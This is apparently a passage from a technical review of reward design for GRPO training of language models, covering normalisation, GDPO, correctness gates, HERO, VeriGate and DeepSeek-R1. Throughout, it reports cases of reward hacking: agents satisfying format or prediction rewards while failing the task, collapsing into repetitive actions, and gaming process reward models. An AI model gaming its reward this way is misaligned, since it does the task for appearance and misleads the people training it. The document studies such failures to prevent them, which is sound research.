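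A designer might give correctness a weight of 0.6 and a soft score with a standard deviation of 0.05 a weight of 0.4. If 8 of 16 rollouts are right, correctness has 15 times the influence of the soft score, although the ratio of the weights is 1.5. If 15 are right, it has about 7 times the influence, and if all 16 are right, it has none.

Normalisation can remove a bonus's effect on training entirely. *Learning Spatiotemporal Sensitivity in Video LLMs via Counterfactual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a bonus that multiplies the reward of every right answer in a group by the same factor, which the division in normalisation then cancels.

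### GDPO: normalising each term separately

GDPO, the method that Liu and colleagues proposed in January 2026, standardises each term before adding them up. For rollout $j$ of question $i$, it computes

$$A_k^{(i,j)} = \frac{r_k^{(i,j)}-\text{mean}_j\big(r_k^{(i,j)}\big)}{\text{std}_j\big(r_k^{(i,j)}\big)}, \qquad A_{\text{sum}}^{(i,j)} = \sum_k w_k A_k^{(i,j)}.$$

It then subtracts the mean of $A_{\text{sum}}$ and divides by the standard deviation, both computed over the whole batch of questions. This last step keeps the advantages from growing as designers add more terms. Liu and colleagues found that training sometimes failed to converge without it.

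The motivating example for GDPO has two rollouts and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. If one rollout gets neither reward and the other gets one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. It gives the same advantages if the second rollout gets both rewards. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second, so satisfying both rewards counts for more.

In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, three rollouts each earn one of two rewards. The first two rollouts earn the same reward and the third earns the other. With equal weights, each rollout's two standardised scores are exact opposites and add up to zero, so GDPO does not give the rollouts the non-zero advantages they describe.

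GDPO preserves the small weight in the all-correct group, where correctness contributes nothing and the soft score contributes at most $0.01 \times 1.34$, or about 0.013. The batch step changes this only moderately as long as correctness still varies in a fair share of the groups. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) calculates that when a single reward varies in $M$ of $B$ groups, the batch step multiplies the advantages by $\sqrt{B/M}$, so they double if the reward varies in a quarter of the groups.

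In mixed groups, GDPO can give a soft score far more influence than a plain sum would. Suppose four of eight rollouts are right, and the weights are 0.55 for correctness and 0.45 for the soft score. One wrong rollout has a soft score of 0.52 and the other seven rollouts have 0.50. In a plain sum, each right rollout earns 0.775 and that wrong one earns 0.234. After separate normalisation, but before the batch step, that wrong rollout gets +0.64 and each right one only +0.38, so a 0.02 lead on the soft score has outweighed correctness. A gate prevents this reversal, because a wrong answer then has the lowest score on both terms.

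### What GDPO achieved

In the best-replicated test, Liu and colleagues trained models to call software tools, with one reward for the right call and another for the right format. They trained each model five times with each method. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, GDPO raised average accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76.3% to 80.7%. For a 3-billion-parameter model, it raised accuracy by 1.7 points and correct formatting by 0.6 points.

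For the mathematics experiments with the 4,000-token limit, they report no repeat runs. The table shows accuracy averaged over their five benchmarks.

| Model | Before training (%) | GRPO (%) | GDPO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 51.7 | 51.8 | 55.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 68.0 | 68.3 | 68.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 71.8 | 70.6 | 70.9 |

Only the smallest model gained much from GDPO over GRPO, and its GRPO run had begun to lose accuracy after about 400 steps. GDPO also kept more responses within the limit.

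Giving the length reward only for right answers made a bigger difference. With this gate, the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 70.3% accuracy with GDPO, but stayed at 68.3% with GRPO. On the competition problems of AIME, GDPO's accuracy rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, but its share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. Lowering the length weight from 1.0 to 0.25 now steadily loosened the length limit, which it had not done without the gate.

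On programming problems, GDPO raised the test pass rate by one to three percentage points with two rewards. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were almost equal, but GDPO produced fewer bugs and fewer overlong responses.

### The dispute over separate normalisation

Verma (2026) reports the opposite in the book *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training: What Broke & Why*. Verma trained a search agent on five terms: word-overlap F1 with the correct answer, grounding in the retrieved text, cost, redundancy and a penalty on actions. Four versions with separate normalisation all did worse than a single gated reward. Verma concludes that separate normalisation diluted the F1 signal, and that the gate had already solved the problem this method was meant to solve.

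Verma also blames correlation between the terms, arguing that their separate signals contradict and partly cancel each other. This explanation works for F1 and cost, because thorough searching improves F1 and worsens cost. It fails for F1 and grounding, because when two scores rise together, their standardised versions add up. *CorrGRPO* (2026), which adjusts advantages for correlation between rewards, also finds that applying its adjustment at GDPO's batch step multiplies every advantage in the batch by the same factor. This changes the size of the update but not the balance between terms.

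Dilution is the more convincing explanation. Normalising each term separately gives them all the same spread, so when five terms have equal weights, correctness is only one of five equally large signals. In a plain sum, correctness can dominate because it varies more. Liu and colleagues had only two or three terms, so correctness kept a larger share.

The gate can't be the full explanation, because on the 7-billion-parameter model GDPO's largest gain over GRPO came when Liu and colleagues gated the length reward. The tasks also differ, since Verma's agent searches over several turns while the mathematics and coding models write a single response. The methods differ too. Verma calls the search-agent method GDPO but says it is not Liu and colleagues' version, and describes no batch-level step.

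Verma's evidence is also weaker. It comes from four runs, one for each version. One crashed or became unstable, and another ran out of memory at about step 213. The other two failed to learn, which is a warning for similar agents but doesn't establish that separate normalisation is harmful in general.

Some evidence also supports separate normalisation with graded scores. In *BalCapRLa*, Ye, Saveris and colleagues (2026) trained models to caption images using three scores from grading models, for precision, coverage of a reference caption, and language quality. They report that a version of GDPO worked better than GRPO. None of the three scores is an exact correctness check that ought to dominate, so the designers probably wanted them to have equal spread.

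They justify the method by noting that GRPO can't distinguish captions that have different strengths but the same total score. This is a weak objection to GRPO, because a designer who adds up scores has already decided that equal totals are equally good. The stronger argument is that the weights have a more predictable effect when every term has the same spread.

### The Dark Room experiments

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (Wang, 2026) tested what happens when a small extra reward is amplified throughout training. The title refers to an old puzzle in theories of the mind about why an agent that wants to minimise surprise doesn't sit in a dark room. The experiments mainly used ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks in which an agent gets 10 points for completing a task within 50 steps and nothing otherwise.

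At every step, the agent also predicted features of what it would see next, and a rule checked the prediction. If $\Phi_t$ is the accuracy of the prediction at step $t$, the extra reward was

$$\lambda\,(\Phi_t - \Phi_{t-1}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

These rewards add up to at most 0.1 over an episode, compared with 10 points for success. But when all attempts at a task fail, predictions supply most of the variation in reward, and normalisation cancels $\lambda$. The advantages reached about ±7, exceeding the ±1.34 of the four-rollout example, because the software standardised up to 200 individual steps together, which allows values up to about 14.

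The agent learned to make its surroundings predictable. In a replay, one collapsed agent visited 1.25 locations per episode, compared with 4.6 for a healthy one, and 93% of its actions repeated the previous action. It made perfect predictions but completed no tasks. As successes became rarer, more groups contained only failures, so the prediction reward had even more influence on training. Weights of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 all led to collapse, with advantages of similar size.

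Wang then used the same reward with other estimators, which turn rewards into advantages. GiGPO adds a second level of grouping at individual steps. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other rollouts, PPO uses a learned baseline, and REINFORCE++ standardises over the whole batch. The success rates in the table are averages of the last six evaluations during training.

| Method | Divides by the group's standard deviation | With prediction reward (%) | Without it (%) | Runs with the reward |
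|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | yes | 1.0, 0.0 | 49.5, 39.1 | 2 |
| GiGPO | yes | 0.0 | not tested | 1 |
| GRPO, terms normalised separately | yes, for each term | 31.2, 42.2 | 49.5, 39.1 | 2 |
| GRPO without all-failed groups | yes | 39.6 | 49.5 | 1 |
| GRPO, mean subtraction only | no | 51.6 | 52.6 | 1 |
| RLOO | no | 40.6 | 44.8 | 1 |
| PPO | no | 37.5 | not tested | 1 |
| REINFORCE++ | no, uses the batch | 48.4 | 55.2 | 1 |

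Removing the division was enough to prevent the collapse. GRPO collapsed in all eleven runs that kept the prediction reward and the ordinary division, across three model sizes, several group sizes and a second environment, the shopping simulation WebShop, so that finding is well supported. The differences among the methods in the table that did not collapse mean little, because in ALFWorld separate normalisation had two runs and each of the others had only one. None of these methods clearly benefited from the prediction reward.

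Separate normalisation avoided the collapse but seems to have lowered scores. In a larger test of 140 tasks, its two runs scored 27.9% and 32.1%, against 42.9% and 40.7% for ordinary GRPO without the prediction reward. Wang attributes this to separate normalisation keeping the weight but still stretching tiny differences to a fixed size. This is a second case of separate normalisation doing badly in a multi-step agent, and unlike Verma's, this one has matched baselines.

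Amplification alone doesn't explain the total failure. When Wang replaced the prediction reward with random numbers of the same variance, the success rate fell to 23.4% but never to zero. The agent could not influence the random numbers, so it could not exploit them.

A correctness gate would have removed the cause of this spiral, which was the prediction reward for failed attempts. A gate still leaves some amplification in all-correct groups, but this should be less dangerous. If optimising the soft score starts to lower accuracy, wrong answers reappear in those groups and the correctness check influences training again. In the ungated case, falling accuracy instead produces more all-failed groups, where the correctness check has no influence.

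Gwak and Ritter's gated bonuses did no visible damage in a short training run on 30 problems. Average accuracy on four benchmarks ended about two points higher with either of two bonuses than without one. By a grading model's scores, one of these bonuses favoured better reasoning than a random choice among correct answers would, and the other favoured worse reasoning. Much of the gain may therefore have had little to do with the quality of the reasoning.

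### Ways to keep a small weight small

The table compares the remedies on the all-correct group, with a soft weight of 0.01. The last column shows the results when the soft scores are ten times closer together. The batch row assumes that rewards have a standard deviation of 0.4 across the batch.

| Method | Advantages for scores of 0.2 to 0.8 | Advantages for scores of 0.47 to 0.53 |
|---|---|---|
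| GRPO | −1.34 to +1.34 | −1.34 to +1.34 |
| GDPO, before its batch step | −0.013 to +0.013 | −0.013 to +0.013 |
| Subtract the mean only | −0.003 to +0.003 | −0.0003 to +0.0003 |
| Subtract the mean, divide by the batch's standard deviation | −0.0075 to +0.0075 | −0.00075 to +0.00075 |
| Add the soft score after normalising correctness | +0.002 to +0.008 | +0.0047 to +0.0053 |
| Skip the soft score | 0 | 0 |

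The simplest remedy is to subtract only the mean, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, but this weakens training on hard questions. According to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026), the update from a correctness check is proportional to the group's standard deviation under GRPO, and to its square when the division by standard deviation is removed. A question with one right answer in 16 then has 23% of the influence of an evenly split one, instead of 48%. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) found that the division helped most in the middle of training on two mathematics datasets. The benefit stopped growing late in training, when all-correct groups are most common, so removing the division then may do little harm.

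Subtracting only the mean can also leave a small reward term too weak for the model to learn from. In the tool-calling experiment, GRPO without division by the standard deviation learned to make the right calls but produced the correct format 0% of the time, averaged over five runs. The correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3, and the format reward only from 0 to 1. Ordinary GRPO probably amplified the format reward in groups with equal correctness scores, enough for the model to learn the format.

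Dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch keeps the overall size of the updates stable. It also preserves the weight the designer gave the similarity score, because most of the batch's variation comes from correctness. The weight is less well preserved if nearly every group in the batch contains only correct answers.

Neither remedy changes the sign of the advantages, so training can still discourage right answers. *Think Twice* (2026), a technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a case with batch-level scaling. A right answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median right answer in its group and 0.5 if it was longer, and a wrong answer earned 0. If half the right answers count as short and a share $p$ of the group is right, the mean reward is $0.75p$. When $p$ is above two-thirds, the mean exceeds the 0.5 that a longer right answer earns, so training makes every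 such answer less likely. If the deduction were 0.1 instead of 0.5, this would happen only when $p$ is above about 95%. *Think Twice* prevents the problem by raising any negative advantage of a right answer to zero.

*ExTra* (2026) avoids the problem by normalising the correctness check first and adding a gated bonus afterwards. The bonus keeps the weight the designer set and is never negative. In an all-correct group it is the only signal, so every right answer becomes more likely, and the highest-scoring one gains most.

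Skipping the soft score in groups where correctness doesn't vary removes the amplification there. The test for such groups must use the correctness check. Many training systems already discard groups whose rewards are all equal, but a soft score makes the rewards in these groups unequal, so they stay in training. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) notes that even adding random numbers to the reward keeps most same-outcome groups in training. One of its baselines identifies such groups by success or failure instead.

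Wang's version, which dropped only the groups where every attempt failed, prevented the collapse. It scored 40.7% on the 140-task test, close to the 42.9% for GRPO without the prediction reward. The rule needs a clear division between right and wrong. In WebShop, the task score is continuous, so attempts in a group rarely tie exactly, and GRPO collapsed even though there were no groups where every attempt strictly failed.

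Skipping also means the policy learns least about explanations on the questions it always answers correctly. Those are the safest questions on which to teach better explanations, so if that is a goal in itself, adding a small bonus after normalisation is probably the better choice.

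## Putting correctness first in search agents and mathematics

A search agent answers a question by running searches, reading the results and deciding what to look up next, often over dozens of steps. In two projects that trained such agents, rewards for good form came at the expense of correctness, and both teams responded by making those rewards depend on a correct answer. In mathematics, researchers have more often kept grading wrong answers but limited the grade's influence.

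### A small format reward in a medical search agent

*QuarkMedSearch* (Lin, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter agent to answer Chinese medical questions that each have one specific answer. One version of the reward added a format score to the correctness score. The agent earned the format score only if it gave an answer before running out of context, the amount of text a model can process at once. It learned to answer in time, whether or not the answer was right. The format score rose steadily during training while correctness went up and down without improving, even though the format score was only a small part of the total reward.

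The replacement pays nothing for a wrong answer:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1.0 & \text{right answer, right format}\\ 0.8 & \text{right answer, wrong format}\\ 0 & \text{wrong answer.}\end{cases}$$

With this reward, correctness and format improved together.

GRPO's normalisation probably explains why such a small term did so much harm. When every rollout for a question is wrong and only some have the right format, the summed reward produces full-sized advantages based on format alone, however small the format term's weight. The replacement reward gives all of these rollouts zero.

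Lin and colleagues conclude that such extra rewards must be strictly gated, but one pair of training curves isn't enough to establish that, and they give benchmark results only for the gated version. On their own 140-question benchmark, reinforcement learning with the gated reward raised accuracy from 52.2% to 55.7%, or about five questions. The gated reward still encourages guessing, because a forced answer earns at least 0.8 if it is right and loses nothing if it is wrong. Guesses seldom succeed on questions like these, but a medical agent that should sometimes say it doesn't know would need a penalty for wrong answers.

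### Five reward terms in a general search agent

Verma's search agent, whose gated reward did better than separate normalisation, began with a plain sum:

$$R = F_1 + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}.$$

Here $F_1$ is word overlap with the correct answer, and grounding is how much of the answer appears in the retrieved passages. The penalties are for tool calls, near-duplicate queries and malformed calls. Verma added these terms because you can't tell from accuracy alone whether an agent found the answer or remembered it.

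At step 500, the agent answered 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50 and grounding to about 88%, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Around step 1,302, the agent's outputs became extremely long and training collapsed. Verma doubled the length limit, but training collapsed again at step 1,416.

The book gives step 1,302 as the point where reward and accuracy diverged, but its figures show this happening somewhere between steps 500 and 1,000. It also describes the agent as having learned to "search a lot", but the figures show only about one query per question by step 1,000. The reward encouraged making a single query because that keeps resource use and redundancy low and still gives the agent a passage to quote, although questions that require two linked facts usually need more.

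Verma argues that changing the weights only moves the exploit. In a sum, the extra terms add reward even when the answer is wrong, so some mix of good behaviour can always earn reward without correctness. If the designer cuts the grounding weight, the agent can turn to whichever term is now easiest to score on. This holds for any sum in which the extra terms keep some weight, although large enough cuts would make the exploit less rewarding on average. Verma reports no systematic test of different weights. The closest experiment replaced the gate with a constant, which seems to amount to a plain sum with smaller weights, and it gave the worst result of four variations on the reward and training method.

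The gated reward is

$$R = F_1 + F_1\,\sigma(F_1)\,A,$$

where $A$ is the combined value of the four other terms and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The multiplier $F_1\,\sigma(F_1)$ is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.17 at an $F_1$ of 0.3, 0.31 at 0.5 and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

A hard gate would use 0 or 1 instead. Verma prefers the smooth version partly because it keeps the reward differentiable, but this doesn't matter in GRPO, which never differentiates the reward. The better reason is that the smooth version gives near misses some credit for grounding. A hard gate would give them none, and on a difficult dataset most early answers may be near misses at best.

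Gating penalties has the side effect that redundant searches reduce the reward only when the answer is right, so a wrong answer after thirty of them isn't penalized. If the penalties in $A$ add up to more than 1.37, a perfect answer earns less than zero and ranks below a completely wrong one. The rule that no weights can rank a wrong answer above a right one under a gate therefore holds only when the gated terms are never negative.

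The gate was only one of the things that kept later runs stable. An ungated run with Clip-Cov, a technique for keeping the policy's outputs varied, did not collapse, but it did worse than the full method. A run on $F_1$ alone collapsed at around step 600 after the agent began to spam searches. The full method's accuracy gain is uncertain because two evaluations of its best checkpoint, each with 500 questions per dataset, averaged 30.8% and 23.1%.

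For agents that navigate websites, Verma recommends leaving the rewards for valid format and safe behaviour ungated, along with a penalty for repeating actions. But an ungated format reward caused the trouble that Lin and colleagues had. Penalising bad format instead wouldn't help, because GRPO subtracts the group mean, so the two produce identical advantages. An ungated format term is probably safe only when nearly every rollout already satisfies it, so that it rarely separates one rollout from another.

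### Ranking every right answer above every wrong one

A reward can keep the grades of wrong answers and still put correctness first. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report*, did this when they trained Alibaba's mathematics models. If $r_m$ is a reward model's score, which can be any number, and $c$ is the correctness check, their reward is

$$r = \sigma(0.5\,r_m) + (c - 1).$$

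The logistic function maps the score to a value between 0 and 1, and the second term subtracts 1 if the answer is wrong. Right answers therefore receive rewards between 0 and 1, and wrong ones between −1 and 0.

A right answer always earns more than a wrong one, but the gap can be small. A right answer with a reward-model score of −4 earns 0.12 and a wrong one with a score of +4 earns −0.12, a gap of 0.24. Two right answers with scores of −4 and +4 differ by 0.76. Within a group, the reward model can therefore affect rewards more than the correctness check does.

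Yang and colleagues trained the reward model to score responses with right final answers above responses with wrong ones, and used no labels for the reasoning. Although they describe the model as a source of feedback on reasoning and intermediate steps, it is better understood as an estimate of whether the final answer is correct than as a separate judgement of the reasoning.

They also chose their training questions so that the score was rarely the only training signal. They sampled eight answers to each question and kept the question only if two to five were right, which left 66,000 questions. Training then used 32 rollouts per question. At a success rate of one in four, all 32 would be wrong for about one question in 10,000. The benchmark results compare finished models, so they don't show how much the reward model's score contributed.

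### HERO: a narrow range for each side

*Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) keeps the same order but gives the reward model much less influence on the reward. It grades answers marked wrong for another reason, which is that exact checks reject many right ones. On 750 responses to problems with awkward answer formats, the best rule-based checker tested accepted no wrong answers but recognised only 68% of the right ones. A reward model with a low pass mark recognised 92% of the right ones but also accepted 46% of the wrong ones.

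Their method, HERO, first divides a group's rollouts by the correctness check. Within each part, it rescales the reward model's scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. If $u$ is the rescaled score, the reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha u & \text{if the check fails}\\ 1-\beta+2\beta u & \text{if it passes.}\end{cases}$$

For problems that are easy to check, the paper sets $\alpha = \beta = 0.05$, so wrong answers earn between −0.05 and 0.05 and right ones earn between 0.95 and 1.05. For other problems, it sets both parameters to 0.1. The paper allows values up to 1, but the two ranges overlap unless $\alpha + \beta$ is less than 1.

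The table shows what each reward does to a group of four after GRPO's normalisation.

| Answer | Reward model's score | Check only | Qwen2.5-Math | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 4 | +1.00 | +1.40 | +1.09 |
| right | −4 | +1.00 | +0.19 | +0.90 |
| wrong | 4 | −1.00 | −0.19 | −0.90 |
| wrong | −4 | −1.00 | −1.40 | −1.09 |

HERO stays close to the plain correctness check as long as the group contains both right and wrong answers. When all four answers are wrong, normalisation stretches the narrow range, so the range no longer helps. With scores of 4, 1, −1 and −4, both rewards give the best wrong answer an advantage of between 1.3 and 1.4. The rescaling also ignores how far apart the scores are, so two right answers scored 4.00 and 4.01 end up at opposite ends of the range.

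HERO then multiplies every reward for a question by a weight that is meant to favour difficult questions:

$$w = w_{\min} + \frac{w_{\max}-w_{\min}}{1+e^{-k(\sigma_u-\bar\sigma)}}.$$

Here $\sigma_u$ is the standard deviation of the reward model's scores for the question, $\bar\sigma$ is its running average, and $k$ controls how sharply the weight rises. The main text gives a range of 0.5 to 2 for the weight, but the appendix gives 0.4 to 3. The weight measures how much the scores vary, so a question that every rollout fails in the same way would count as easy.

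If HERO applies this weight to the rewards, as its formula states, ordinary GRPO cancels it, because the weight is the same for every rollout in the group. The weight would have an effect if the code multiplies the advantages instead, as the paper's heading "advantage reweighting" suggests.

### What HERO achieved

Tao and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 problems at a time. The table gives average accuracy in percent. An exact checker graded the easy-to-check tests and GPT-4o graded the others.

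| Training problems | Test problems | Reward model only | Check only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| easy to check | easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| easy to check | hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| hard to check | easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| hard to check | hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| mixed | easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| mixed | hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

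HERO was best in every row. It also beat the check alone by 2 to 7 points on average with a weaker 8-billion-parameter model. (For the reward model alone, the paper prints the same four easy-test scores after training on hard-to-check and on mixed problems, so one set is probably a copying error.)

When Tao and colleagues trained on hard-to-check problems with the reward model alone, the average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, but accuracy on MATH500, a standard set of competition problems, fell from around 75% at step 50 to close to zero by step 150. The table doesn't show this collapse, so its figures for the reward model alone must come from an earlier checkpoint.

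The next table shows which parts of HERO mattered when the training problems were easy to check. HardVerify-Math is one of the two hard-to-check tests.

| Reward | Easy-to-check tests (%) | HardVerify-Math (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Check only | 58.3 | 61.0 |
| Best weighted sum of check and score | 58.7 | 61.4 |
| Score grades right answers only | 59.4 | 62.2 |
| Score grades wrong answers only | 61.4 | 68.4 |
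| HERO without question weights | 60.8 | 69.4 |
| Full HERO | 62.0 | 73.2 |

(The paper doesn't label the figures for grading right answers only, but its description fits that version.)

The plain sum was hardly better than the check alone. This may be partly because of scale. If Tao and colleagues added raw scores, which can differ by several points, the reward model could dominate even with a weight of 0.1. The comparison between grading only right answers and grading only wrong ones is more useful, because grading only right answers is a gate. It gained about one point over the check, while grading only wrong answers gained three points on the easy tests and seven on HardVerify-Math. That test has 250 questions with one answer each, which gives a sampling error of about three points, so the apparent benefit of the question weights could be chance.

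A reward model 10 times larger made little difference, raising accuracy by 0.8 points on the easy tests and lowering it by 1.8 points on HardVerify-Math.

Tao and colleagues also measured how well the reward model separates right answers from wrong ones. For each group with both kinds of answer, they calculated the AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The median was 0.92, but the mean was only 0.79 because the model did badly on some groups, including about 14% where it was close to guessing.

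This supports HERO less than it seems to. The check already separates right answers from wrong ones, and HERO uses the score only to rank answers within each group. A model with a perfect AUROC could still rank the wrong answers at random. The study did not test whether wrong answers with higher scores contained better reasoning.

### VeriGate: step scores only when every answer is wrong

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) uses the soft score only when every answer in a group is wrong, because the correctness check can't distinguish between them. In that case, a process reward model scores each step. If a group contains both right and wrong answers, training is ordinary GRPO on the correctness check. If every answer is right, the group provides no training signal.

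Each step gets credit for its own score and for the scores of all later steps in the same solution:

$$c_{i,j} = \sum_{k=j}^{S_i} r_{i,k}, \qquad A_{i,j} = \frac{c_{i,j}-\bar c}{\sigma(c)}.$$

Here $r_{i,k}$ is the score of step $k$ in solution $i$, which has $S_i$ steps. The mean $\bar c$ and standard deviation $\sigma(c)$ cover all steps of all solutions in the group.

Suppose one wrong solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1, and another has 0.9 and 0.2. Adding each step's score to the scores of the steps after it gives totals of 1.8, 0.9 and 0.1 for the longer solution and 1.1 and 0.2 for the shorter one. Normalizing all five totals together gives advantages of +1.57, +0.13 and −1.15 for the longer solution and +0.45 and −0.99 for the shorter one. Training therefore encourages the promising early steps and discourages the final step of each solution, where it went wrong.

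Because the step scores are positive, extra steps raise this total, as they do in other sums of step scores. If the shorter solution opens with an extra filler step that scores 0.9, that step gets +1.37, the largest advantage in the group. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the advantages don't change if every total for a question is shifted or scaled by the same amount. A uniform rise in scores therefore earns no extra reward, but the proof doesn't cover filler, which raises some totals more than others. The damage is limited because the step scores drop out as soon as one rollout gets the answer right.

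They tested the gate on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, once with a single score per solution (the product of its step scores) and once with separate credit for each step. Without the gate, the step scores were the only reward. The figures below are averages calculated from their results on six benchmarks.

| Use of the step scores | Without the gate (%) | With the gate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One score per solution | 10.0 | 26.7 |
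| Separate credit for each step | 21.7 | 27.8 |

Ordinary GRPO averaged 24.8% and Dr. GRPO, the variant that subtracts only the mean, averaged 26.6%. The gate clearly matters, but crediting each step separately adds little once the gate is in place. Agrawal and colleagues also tried adding the correctness check to every step's score on every question, with weights from 0 to 1. Giving the check more weight did not consistently improve accuracy and sometimes lowered it.

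The paper reports an average improvement over GRPO of about 20% for this model and 12% for one with 7 billion parameters. These are averages of relative gains, which small tests can inflate. In percentage points, the average gains are 3.0 and 1.6. Most of the smaller model's gain comes from solving about ten more problems on AMC, a competition test, and a third of the larger model's gain comes from one question on AIME.

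Although the correctness check comes first, the method often falls back on the process reward model. With eight rollouts per question, the smaller model got every answer wrong on 46% of questions in the MATH training set, and on 40% after one pass of ordinary GRPO. On the harder DAPO-MATH dataset, the figures were 83% and 78%. The process reward model's scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH500 but much less well on DAPO-MATH, where the method relies on them more often.

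Agrawal and colleagues used a second process reward model to check whether the policy was gaming the one used in training. A policy trained on one score per solution, without the gate, averaged 0.51 on the training model but only 0.03 on the second. VeriGate's policy averaged 0.20 and 0.14, which suggests much less gaming. But the two policies answered only 1.7% and 1.6% of the questions correctly, so any improvement in VeriGate's reasoning had not yet led to more correct answers on this test.

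### No signal or a doubtful one

The methods differ mainly in what they do when the correctness check can't separate the rollouts.

| Method | Right and wrong answers | All wrong | All right |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuarkMedSearch | check, plus format among right answers | no signal | format |
| Qwen2.5-Math | check, with the score ranking each side | score | score |
| HERO | check, with a smaller influence from the score | score | score |
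| VeriGate | check only | step scores | no signal |

When every answer in a group is wrong, a strict gate gives the policy nothing to learn from. A bounded score still provides a training signal, but that signal depends entirely on the grader and may be misleading. The bound guarantees only that a wrong answer never outranks a right one in the same group, so when there is no right answer, training can still strongly reinforce the most plausible wrong one.

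Designers can make the choice less important by reducing the number of all-wrong groups. Larger groups help, because a policy that succeeds 5% of the time gets every answer wrong in 66% of groups of eight but only 19% of groups of 32. Choosing questions by difficulty, as both Yang and colleagues and Lin and colleagues did, also helps. Verma warns that a gate will not fix a policy that almost never succeeds, and suggests starting with supervised training, giving partial credit or gradually increasing the difficulty.

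In mathematics, the results from HERO and VeriGate favour grading wrong answers in some form. Their graders had learned to recognise valid steps or right answers, so a high score for a wrong solution may indicate real progress. HERO's exact check also rejected some right answers, and the reward model restored part of the lost credit by grading the rejected answers.

Neither advantage carries over well to the four-option pharmacology question. Matching the chosen option to the key rejects no right answers. Even a policy that guesses at random would get all 16 answers wrong only about 1% of the time, so a strict gate loses little signal unless the policy consistently chooses the same wrong option. In that case, a similarity score would reinforce whichever defence of the wrong drug most resembled the reference explanation. The strict gate is therefore the safer choice for multiple-choice questions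 with reference rationales, although none of these studies tested the two approaches on such a task.

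## Limiting when the soft score applies: DeepSeek-R1 and a video-editing agent

Besides using a gate to limit which rollouts can earn a soft score, a designer can include the score in the reward for only part of training. Soft scores become less reliable as training moves the policy away from its starting model, so using them for less of training should give the policy less opportunity to game them. DeepSeek added learned rewards only at the end of training. Training for a video-editing agent instead started with step scores and gradually phased them out.

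### Preference rewards at the end of DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek trained a first model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for accuracy and format. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes four training stages for the full DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek fine-tuned a base model on examples of reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards for accuracy, format and keeping to one language. It then ran a second round of fine-tuning, on about 800,000 samples, and a second round of reinforcement learning, which added preference rewards from learned models. According to besthub.dev's *How DeepSeek‑R1’s Reinforcement Learning Earned a Nature Cover*, a blog summary, DeepSeek used the preference rewards only in the last 400 steps, and the helpfulness model scored only the final summary, not the reasoning before it.

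The supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (*Nature*, September 2025) describes the training data, which includes 26,000 mathematics questions, 17,000 programming problems, 15,000 logic questions and 22,000 multiple-choice science questions. Each science question has four to eight options, and the accuracy reward is 1 for choosing the right one and 0 otherwise, regardless of how good the explanation is.

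The learned rewards applied to a separate set of general requests, such as creative writing, so correctness and helpfulness seldom competed within a GRPO group, unlike in the pharmacology example. But both rewards trained the same model, so learning to get high scores from the helpfulness model could still make it worse at reasoning.

DeepSeek observed this in a run with the helpfulness model. Over about 700 steps, the reward rose while performance fell on problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The plot's axis for the share of problems solved on the first attempt runs only from 28% to 36%, so the share probably fell by no more than about eight percentage points. DeepSeek doesn't show a matching run without the helpfulness model, so other causes can't be ruled out.

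### Why R1-Zero had no learned rewards

*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) quotes the DeepSeek team as saying it left learned reward models out of R1-Zero because of the risk of reward hacking in large-scale training. The supplement plots R1-Zero's training for about 10,000 steps, some 14 times as long as the run in which coding got worse. DeepSeek expected the policy to move far from where it began, so it periodically replaced the reference model in its KL penalty with the latest policy. The penalty therefore no longer kept the policy close to the text a reward model had been trained on.

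The team also tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to tell whether an intermediate step is correct. A learned step score also "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining the scorer takes extra computing power and complicates the process. "Inevitably" is too strong, because Cheng and colleagues kept a run stable by checking the answers to a tenth of the problems, although their run with doubled step scores eventually collapsed.

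Using preference rewards late in training doesn't seem to have harmed DeepSeek-R1's coding. Accuracy on the LiveCodeBench programming test rose from 81.4% to 83.5% on medium problems and from 33.2% to 34.4% on hard ones between the last intermediate checkpoint and the finished model. The final stage also included problems with checkable answers, which may have offset some harm from the preference rewards.

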